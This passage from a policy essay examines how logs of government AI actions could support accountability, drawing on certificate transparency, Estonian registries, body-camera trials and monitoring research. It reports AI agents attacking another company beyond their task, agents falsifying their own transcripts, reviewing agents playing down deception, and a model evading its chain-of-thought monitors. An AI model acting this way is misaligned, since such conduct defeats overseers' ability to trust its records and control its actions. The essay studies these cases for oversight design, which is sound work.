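The gap narrows further if the payment system accepts software commands only through the recording proxy, because an unlisted agent cannot then stop a payment directly. However, a caseworker could paste a claimant's file into an unapproved chatbot, read its advice and type the "stop" command herself. The database would show an ordinary human action, and no log of AI actions can close that gap. Inspectors would have to look for such use by checking network traffic for connections to AI services and by interviewing staff, who might be more candid if a first admission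 carried no penalty.

### Instructions given off the record

The instructions field of an entry contains what somebody told the AI system. It would not contain a conversation the day before in which a minister told that official to find reasons to cut off claimants in a particular town. Such conversations may leave no record. In March 2025, for example, senior American officials discussed strikes in Yemen in a Signal group chat where some messages were set to delete automatically.

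Senior US officials used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to discuss air strikes in Yemen, and set some messages to delete themselves after one week and others after four. The group had 19 members, including a journalist from The Atlantic whom the national security adviser had invited. When the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's watchdog, asked for the defence secretary's messages, it received only a partial copy from his personal phone and had to rely partly on the transcript The Atlantic had published.

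The watchdog group American Oversight (2025) sued the heads of five agencies under the Federal Records Act. In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Judge James Boasberg found that the agencies' written rules were probably adequate, because they required staff to copy official messages to a government account, generally within 20 days. He could do nothing about messages that had already disappeared, since American Oversight had argued that nobody could recover them. For chats that still existed, he ordered the agency heads to notify the acting archivist, Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state and had been in the Yemen chat. Rubio then had to inform Congress and ask the attorney general to act.

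The case ended without a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law. American Oversight's list of filings shows that all five agencies submitted further declarations on 30 April 2026. The court dismissed the case the next day at the request of both sides, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026).

Another lawsuit suggests that the practice continued after the Yemen chat became public. Democracy Forward's *New Evidence of Potential Unlawful Destruction and Removal of Important Federal Records* (2026), a letter from the advocacy group to the National Archives, describes screenshots that the group believes date from July or August 2025. They show a Signal group that included Rubio, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Messages in it disappeared after eight hours, so a rule that allows 20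 days to copy a message would do little to preserve them.

Software can copy messages before they are deleted. The State Department told a court that it had installed such a program on Rubio's government phone on 21 July 2025, and that the program kept every Signal message, even those the sender had set to delete. This is similar to sending a log entry to a custodian, except that the executive keeps the copy. The program also works only on phones where it is installed, and Democracy Forward suspects that Rubio had also been using an unofficial phone. Nobody has established whether the program missed any messages.

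A court can extend the duty to copy messages. The American Historical Association reports that Judge Bates's May 2026 order on presidential records forbids the officials it covers from sending such records by text or disappearing message without copying an official account. But neither software nor a court order can capture everything people say to each other. Boasberg's opinion describes an earlier case about the Environmental Protection Agency, in which the plaintiff alleged that staff were told orally not to create written records on matters of substance, and that the agency had banned note-taking in meetings and installed a $25,000 soundproof booth.

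None of these disputes was about AI, and a log of AI actions would not have preserved the conversations. But somebody has to put the minister's wishes into a form the benefits agent can use, either as a request about one claimant or as a change to the agent's standing instructions, and the log entry identifies the official who did this. An investigator can then ask her under oath who told her to do it. She might lie or forget, but without the entry the investigator might not know whom to ask.

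### False entries

The log cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was made. It preserves a lie, or an honest mistake in the register of incoming post, just as it preserves a true entry. A capable AI system might also interfere with the records of its own actions, which is another reason to keep the recorder outside its control.

A false statement is easier to expose once its date and wording are fixed. In September 2025, a State Department official told a court that Marco Rubio did not use auto-delete functions when sending messages that might be federal records. According to The Atlantic's *Marco Rubio’s Disappearing Signal Chat*, the department had dropped this claim by the following spring. An anonymous source told the magazine that about two months after the statement, Rubio had set a chat with other senior officials to delete its messages. The department disputed that he did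 this regularly but would not discuss the specific instance.

This does not prove the statement was false when the department made it. The source described a later event, and another member could have set the timers in Democracy Forward's screenshots. But journalists could at least compare the evidence with the department's exact words, because the department could not edit the court's file.

Auditors could routinely pick entries at random and check them against sources the agency does not control, such as the postal service's delivery records or the claimant's bank statements. If 5% of the recorded reasons were false, a random sample of 60 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one false reason. Auditors would still need a reliable outside source to identify each false reason in the sample.

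Checking a sample of entries would probably miss a lie about a single claimant, so the agency should also send each claimant the relevant parts of their entry with the decision letter. The claimant may be the only person who knows that no review letter arrived.

### Why the AI system acted

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it.

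*Lie to Me* (2026) reports such tests on several reasoning models. Three of them usually mentioned the hint in their reasoning but almost never in the answer they gave the user:

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

This is a good reason for the benefits agency to log the agent's reasoning as well as the explanation it writes in the claimant's file. The agency may not be able to if its AI supplier provides only a summary of the reasoning.

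The reasoning can also omit what influenced the decision. In *Lie to Me*, models were less likely to mention the influence of social pressure than the influence of hints about breaking rules. An official might apply social pressure by telling the agent "I'm sure this one is cheating", and the agent might then cite the unanswered letter without mentioning her remark. The remark would still appear in the instructions field if she typed it.

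Estimates of how often models' reasoning is faithful also depend on the grader. In the same study, one automated method classed 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6%. Some researchers think such tests are too pessimistic. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a related study, cites a 2025 post by the research organisation METR. According to the post's title, reasoning "may be highly informative" even when it is unfaithful in this sense.

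Agencies cannot assume that the reasoning of future models will remain as easy to monitor. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI's fuller technical account calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

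Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and it sometimes succeeded. But in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

The reasoning of other companies' models could be even harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so allow more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on keeping models' reasoning readable.

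Auditors can learn something about the agent's reasons by running the case again, without reading its explanation. They would give the same version of the agent the same file and instructions 100 times, then remove the unanswered letter and run the agent another 100 times. If the agent stopped the payment 95 times with the letter and 93 times without it, the letter probably made little difference. They could then test the official's remark in the same way.

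The log records the model version, the settings and the data the agent consulted, which helps in rerunning the agent on the same case. Somebody must also have kept the original contents of the file and the model itself, which may be difficult if the supplier has withdrawn that version. The rerun shows how the agent tends to behave in such a case, but not for certain why it acted on 12 March.

### Advice and training

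AI can influence decisions that humans make. The Agriculture Department uses it to make recommendations when deciding on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (2026). If a human official then signs the permit, a log that covers only commands and decisions by AI systems would not include the AI's recommendation.

A law could narrow this gap by treating any recommendation about a particular case as an AI action. One log entry would record the recommendation, and a later entry would record the official's decision and how long she took to make it. If officials followed 990 of 1,000 recommendations and spent 12 seconds on each, the AI system would in practice be making the decisions.

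Agencies would also have to identify the recommendations that matter most. The Agriculture Department's inspector general chose eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested a serious effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, and asked for the department's assessment of each. The department had not carried out or documented the required reviews.

A log can't easily show which decisions an AI's general advice influenced. An official might ask a chatbot how strict the agency should be with late replies, then apply the answer to hundreds of cases over the following year. Even if the log contained the conversation, nothing would link it to those cases. To learn that the advice had influenced them, investigators would have to ask the official how she reached her decisions or hear about it from a colleague.

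Training can influence decisions even when nobody gives any advice. Suppose the supplier trained the benefits agent on past decisions by caseworkers who distrusted claimants from one region. The agent might treat those claimants more harshly even though its instructions never mentioned the region. Every log entry could still be accurate. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a deliberate version of this problem when they ask how Congress and the public could be confident that a government AI system has no "backdoor" that would make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions.

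No log of actions can show everything a model might do. Auditors need access to the model itself so they can test it on invented cases that differ only in the claimant's region. This should expose a broad bias, but could easily miss a backdoor that operates only in rare conditions. Auditors could also inspect the supplier's training data and instructions, although the supplier might resist this to protect trade secrets.

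### Harm spread over thousands of entries

Suppose the agent also chooses which claimants receive a review letter. It writes to 20,000 of the 100,000 claimants in districts that voted for the opposition, and to 5,000 of the 100,000 in districts that voted for the government. One in ten recipients in each group fails to answer, so 2,000 people lose their payments in opposition districts and 500 in government districts. A judge who read any one of the 2,500 entries would find a lawful reason for stopping the payment.

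This kind of harm can be easier to find in a log than in paper files, because an auditor can count the entries by district. For this to work, the log has to include decisions to send letters as well as decisions to stop payments, and the auditor has to be able to read the district in each entry. The count would not show that anyone intended to punish opposition voters. The agent might have chosen claimants whose files were out of date, and more of them might live in opposition districts.

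The log may also not show selective prosecution, in which officials single people out for improper reasons. Each defendant may be guilty, and the entries about their cases would not include equally guilty people whom the system passed over. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI requires fundamentally rethinking the law on selective prosecution.

Harm spread across several agencies is harder to detect. A critic of the government might face a tax audit, a benefits review and a delayed permit in the same month, each with a plausible explanation. A custodian could find the pattern by matching everyone's entries across agencies, but would then hold a detailed file on each citizen's dealings with the state. A safer approach would be to let anyone who believes officials have targeted them complain to a court or ombudsman, who could then request only that person's entries.

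### Cases the AI system never took up

An AI system can also do harm by failing to act, and a log of actions has no entry for that. A fraud-investigation agent might never open a tip about a minister's friend, or a benefits agent might leave an application unread for months.

An agency could expose many such omissions by numbering every tip and application when it arrives, before the agent sees it. The agent would then have to produce an outcome for each number by a deadline, even if the outcome was "no action". If 10,000 tips arrived and the log contained 9,940 outcomes, the custodians could ask about the other 60. They could also count the "no action" entries and examine a sample of them.

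Logging a reason for each case the AI system ignores would not help when the agency has to find the cases itself. A tax authority, for example, already holds millions of returns, and its AI system chooses the few that humans should examine. Logging why it ignored each of the others would produce a huge number of almost identical entries. Auditors would learn more by having people examine a random sample of the ignored returns without knowing what the system had concluded.

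Complaints reveal some omissions better than others. Someone who applies for money and gets no answer will probably complain, because she needs it. Someone whose tax return the system should have questioned but didn't has no reason to complain, so random samples matter most where the omission benefits the person concerned.

### Harm done by the log itself

The entries also record which civil servants approved cases, when and how often they did so, and which files they asked an agent to find. A manager could use the entries to rank staff by speed. An administration looking for the source of a leak could search for everyone who had asked about the subject. The risk of such a search would discourage leaks by the human employees who remain.

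A law could forbid agencies from using the log in personnel decisions, except to investigate a particular case of misconduct. It could also require an entry for every search of the log, so that custodians would notice a search for one employee's name. The staff number could be readable only with the custodians' consent, although the agency would probably have the same information in its own login records. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an anonymous and untraceable way to reach inspectors general and other watchdogs. Such a channel would have to stay outside the log.

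Officials may also write less if they expect outsiders to read it. A log of AI actions could lead them to use more telephone calls and disappearing messages, depriving historians and courts of records they might otherwise have had. Limiting the log to what people tell the AI system, and excluding their discussions with one another, would reduce this incentive. Ordinary record-keeping laws would still apply to those discussions. Some officials would avoid writing things down anyway, as the Signal groups suggest, but they could not make an AI agent stop a payment without instructing it in some form.

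The log could also give false assurance. A minister could truthfully announce that the government had logged 40 million AI actions and that every cryptographic check had succeeded, even if the government's most troubling systems had no recorder. The US Department of Agriculture published its required AI strategy and annual AI inventory, but its inspector general could not confirm that the inventory was complete and warned that relying on self-reporting can create a "false sense of security".

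To make such an announcement less misleading, the operator could publish three more figures: how many AI systems the government knows it has, how many of them have recorders, and how many unlisted systems inspectors found that year. The last figure should come from the inspectors, with an account of where they looked, because an agency that never searches for unlisted systems will report none.

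## Have comparable logs led anyone to act?

A custodian with a perfect copy of the March entry might never read it, or might read it but have no power to restart the payment. No government is known to have tried the whole arrangement, so there is no direct evidence of how often either would happen. The closest evidence comes from website certificates, Estonia's public registries, police body cameras and an outside investigation of AI agents that attacked another company.

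### Symantec's test certificates

In mid-September 2015, Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had never ordered. SecurityWeek reported that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it. It was an "extended validation" certificate, which involves stricter identity checks and which Chrome had required authorities to log since January. Google blocked the certificate and contacted Symantec, which found that its staff had also issued test certificates for opera.com. According to Opera's *Misissued certificates*, the company heard about these only the following week.

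Symantec first admitted to 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec then did a second audit and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice to April 2009, which means Symantec's staff had missed or tolerated it for more than six years.

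Chrome's developers required Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016. They also asked the company to explain why its first audit had missed so much, and to undergo an outside audit that would check, among other things, whether anyone could alter or delete Symantec's internal logs.

In January 2017, a message on a public mailing list drew attention to more suspicious certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security problems there for some time. Chrome's developers decided to stop trusting all certificates from Symantec's old systems. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, describes this as a consensus among browser makers. In April 2018, Chrome stopped trusting existing certificates that Symantec had issued before it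 had to log every certificate. It stopped trusting the rest that October. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor.

The logs contributed a great deal to this outcome, but so did the browsers' power to refuse a certificate. An audit office that finds a false reason in the March entry usually cannot stop the agency from acting on it. Even the browser makers took 21 months to get from the mailing-list message to the final cut-off, because a sudden cut-off would have broken many innocent companies' websites.

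Symantec was also easier to catch than a government that wanted to hide something would be, because Symantec had itself logged the google.com certificate. Educated Guesswork observes that many certificate authorities' failures are simple mistakes they are not trying to conceal, which outsiders can find once the authorities have to publish everything.

### Entries that nobody noticed

Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that only a domain's owner can tell whether a certificate for it is unauthorised. A monitoring service can report a new certificate, but not whether the owner asked for it. Symantec likewise concluded in its report on the 2015 incident that logging works in combination with monitoring by domain owners.

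Even an expert owner of an internet address may fail to notice unauthorised certificates for it in the public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued and logged 12 such certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. Cloudflare operates such logs and offers its customers alerts about new certificates, but for more than 18 months it noticed none of them.

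Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) blames three failures in the company's monitoring. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, its filters were too weak, and its staff could not keep up with reviewing the results by hand. The alerts were so noisy that the company had not switched them on for all its domains. Two outside reports then got lost in its system for handling them, before staff noticed a third on a public mailing list on 3 September 2025.

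Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, began blocking the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, and Fina cancelled the last of them within 18 hours. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Red Sift, which sells monitoring and so has an interest in showing that it is needed, gives a more serious example. Someone, allegedly German law enforcement, obtained a certificate for the chat service jabber.ru and used it to intercept messages. The certificate was in the logs, but nobody was checking them.

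A log of benefits decisions would have the same problem, because claimants will not search it themselves. Each claimant would need to receive her entry with the decision letter. Custodians would also need complaints staff who could recognise a serious report among many trivial ones. Cloudflare, for example, lost about 30 hours because warnings were misfiled.

### Estonia's registries

Hash-based timestamps have protected records in Estonia's health, court, legislative, security and business systems since 2012, according to e-Estonia, the government's promotional website. A registry keeps each record and sends only its hash to Guardtime, the Estonian company that supplies the technology. Guardtime combines the hashes it receives each second into a tree, and periodically publishes a summary hash in newspapers.

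This exposes tampering by insiders, as Guardtime claims in its marketing, but only if somebody rechecks the records. Estonian agencies exchange data through a network called X-Road. The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions, which maintains the software, has said that X-Road contains no blockchain technology, though some accounts describe it as a blockchain.

The official evidence is stronger for logs of who has read people's data. Estonians can use a "data tracker" on the state portal to see which institutions have looked them up in participating registries, and the health portal shows who has opened their medical records. Anyone who finds an unexplained lookup can ask the institution about it or complain to the Data Protection Inspectorate. The inspectorate has fined police officers and health workers who looked people up without a work reason.

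These punishments were based on ordinary access records, so they do not show that the timestamps have ever helped catch an official rewriting a file. They suggest that a log is more useful when the people in it can read it and a regulator can fine the person responsible. But a police officer who looks up a neighbour breaks his employer's rules, so the employer has little reason to protect him. The benefits agency would be less helpful if its own leaders had ordered the false entry. The tracker also omits registries that have not joined, and it can hide lookups made for a criminal investigation.

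### Police body cameras

Randomised trials of police body cameras are the best evidence on whether people behave differently when a machine records them. An early trial in Rialto, California, involved only 54 officers. They used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them.

A much larger trial in Washington, DC, had a different result. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, who published the results in 2017 and again in a scientific journal in 2019, randomly assigned 2,224 Metropolitan Police Department officers to wear a camera or not. They did this within each police district to make the two groups comparable. They compared use of force, public complaints, arrests and the court outcomes of charges, and found no statistically significant difference on any of the main measures.

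One possible reason is that officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, and so may have behaved as if someone were recording them too. The department had also spent years reforming its use of force, which may have left less to improve.

Later reviews found mixed results. Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found that cameras had no consistent effect on the use of force, although complaints tended to fall. Williams and colleagues (2021), who also weighed costs against benefits, estimated that cameras reduced complaints by 17% and use of force by nearly 10%.

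Officers' control over the camera may explain some of the variation. Ariel and colleagues (2016) combined ten trials and found no overall effect on force. With cameras, force was 37% lower where officers followed the instruction to record every encounter and 71% higher where they chose when to record. The researchers made this comparison after the trials, and a well-run police department might both follow the recording rules and use less force for other reasons. But Lum and colleagues also thought limiting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force.

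These trials varied who wore a camera but did not test the effect of who controlled the footage afterwards. The police department normally kept it. ProPublica examined 79 killings by US police in June 2022 for which body-camera footage existed, and found that about 18 months later the authorities had released it in only 33 cases. A trial that sent footage immediately to an independent body might or might not produce better results than the one in Washington.

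Logging will not deter an AI agent, so any deterrent effect would have to be on the officials who instruct it. The trials suggest caution about expecting much deterrence. But they measured behaviour, and a log that deterred nobody could still help a judge later.

### What outsiders could reconstruct about AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

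About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers had more detailed evidence than investigations of human officials usually obtain. They could tell when the agents turned to Hugging Face and which ones gave out assignments. From the agents' written reasoning, they concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored, and that agents joined in even though they recognised it was outside their task.

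The researchers also checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. But many transcripts had parts missing, so they believed they had only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. An audit office could use the same method by drawing cases from the payment database and looking for them in the log.

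The investigation also found that agents with access to their own records sometimes falsified them. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified step, in which the record showed a different command from the one that had run. The researchers found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler falsifications. Custodians would have preserved the false steps, so giving them copies early does not replace a recorder that the agent cannot access.

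OpenAI collected the message-board data on 20 July. By then, agents had gained control of systems that could probably have let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so, but this would have been much easier to check if a copy of each message had been sent outside OpenAI as soon as the message appeared.

The outsiders also depended on the company. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says the report notes any removals important to its conclusions. The first batch held only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set after the researchers pointed out the gaps. OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and METR acknowledges that its staff had in mind, while drafting and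 editing, that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its findings.

OpenAI says it deactivated the main model involved after the incident. The outsiders' report did not prompt that decision, and their remit did not include judging OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

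### Reading a million entries a day

If an agency logged a million AI actions a day and each reviewer could read 200 entries a day, reading everything would take 5,000 reviewers, and reading a 1% sample would take 50. An agent may search a dozen files before it stops a single payment, so reviewers could save time by reading all the actions in a case together, though each case would take longer to read than one entry.

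Random samples are good at measuring common faults. The sample size needed depends on how rare the fault is, and hardly at all on the size of the log. If one entry in 1,000 gives a false reason, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such entry, whether the log holds a million entries or a hundred million. Fifteen reviewers could read that sample in a day. Random samples are poor at finding rare abuses, however. If 100 of the day's million actions were improper, the 50 reviewers would on average come across one in their 1% sample.

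Alerts can do much better. Suppose software flags 90 of the 100 improper actions but also wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. Reviewing the resulting 10,090 or so alerts again takes 50 people, but they now see 90 real cases. Only one alert in 112 is real, however, and a tired reviewer may dismiss it with the rest. If better software wrongly flags only 0.1% of proper actions, the total falls to about 1,090 alerts, which six reviewers can handle, and one in 12 is real. Cloudflare's experience suggests that the software with the 1% false-alarm rate would soon be switched off.

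Forethought, which proposes automated flagging, expects AI's speed to make it harder for human overseers to keep up. The METR investigation relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. Its researchers say they could not have finished in the time they had without it. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Short entries about benefits would cost far less to review.

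The reviewing agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One played down an agent's deception. When the researchers asked for a second review, another agent suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the incident, because other agents had approved the deceiving agent's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied in its analysis. The results also depended on how broadly each search defined a fault. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches found about 50%.

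Custodians should therefore use both alerts and random samples. The alerts would focus on a few serious kinds of action, such as stopped payments and searches for journalists, while people read a random sample without knowing what the software had flagged. If they found improper entries that the software had missed, the alerts would need work. Custodians could also add invented bad cases to the review queue, but not to the log, to measure how many the software and the human reviewers caught. At least two custodians should use different AI models, so that one may catch what the other misses.

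### What could follow from a finding

Finding the false entry helps the claimant only if somebody must then act on it. The main options differ in who must act and who else might suffer.

| Consequence | Who has to act | Who else it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A custodian | People whose details become public |
| Suspension of funds | Congress, or an official applying a condition Congress has set | Claimants, if the money pays for benefits |
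| Injunction | A judge, after somebody sues | People who depend on the system the judge stops |
| Making an unlogged decision void | Nobody in advance; the person affected can rely on the rule | People who benefited from an unlogged decision |

Publication is the easiest option to arrange, and it can work without formal powers. GAO's performance reports show that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. But many of those recommendations concern management problems that agencies may be glad to fix, and four years is too long for someone living on disability payments. Publicity worked better against Symantec because it reached browser makers, who could refuse the company's certificates.

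Suspending funds puts more pressure on an agency, but cutting a benefits agency's budget would harm claimants. Congress could instead suspend only the funds for the AI system's contract, so that staff would have to process cases themselves until the agency reconnected the recorder. If Congress wrote this condition into the spending law beforehand, it would not need a new majority after each breach.

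A judge could issue a precise injunction, such as ordering the agency to reconnect the recorder or to stop using one faulty version of the agent. But someone with standing has to sue, and a single case may not help everyone, because the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people beyond the parties to a lawsuit in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). Other claimants might have to bring a class action, and the log could help lawyers find those claimants.

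Treating an unlogged decision as void comes closest to what browsers do. Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks the required promises from log operators to record it, and the website's owner has to fix the problem. Similarly, an agency that stopped a payment without obtaining log receipts would have to make the decision again. The rule should work only in the citizen's favour, because otherwise an agency could cancel a disability award that its own software had failed to log. For secret searches, a court could instead exclude evidence from an unlogged search, although this would not help people who are never prosecuted.

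This rule does not cover the lie in the March entry, because the agency logged it correctly. The judge would have to reverse that decision in the ordinary way, and somebody would have to decide who was to blame. Treitz finds that even Certificate Transparency does not fully specify the conditions for blaming a party, and argues that a good system should identify everyone responsible and never accuse anyone innocent. A law on AI logs should therefore specify in advance which failures count against the operator, the maker of the recorder, a custodian or the official who gave the instruction.

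The law could also increase the consequences in stages, as Chrome's developers did with Symantec. They first demanded fuller logging and an outside audit, and withdrew trust only after further failures, on a timetable that gave websites time to switch. A benefits agency with one missing batch of entries might have to explain the gap publicly and redo the decisions. If the gaps continued, the agency would lose permission to let its AI agent stop payments, but the agent could still make them.
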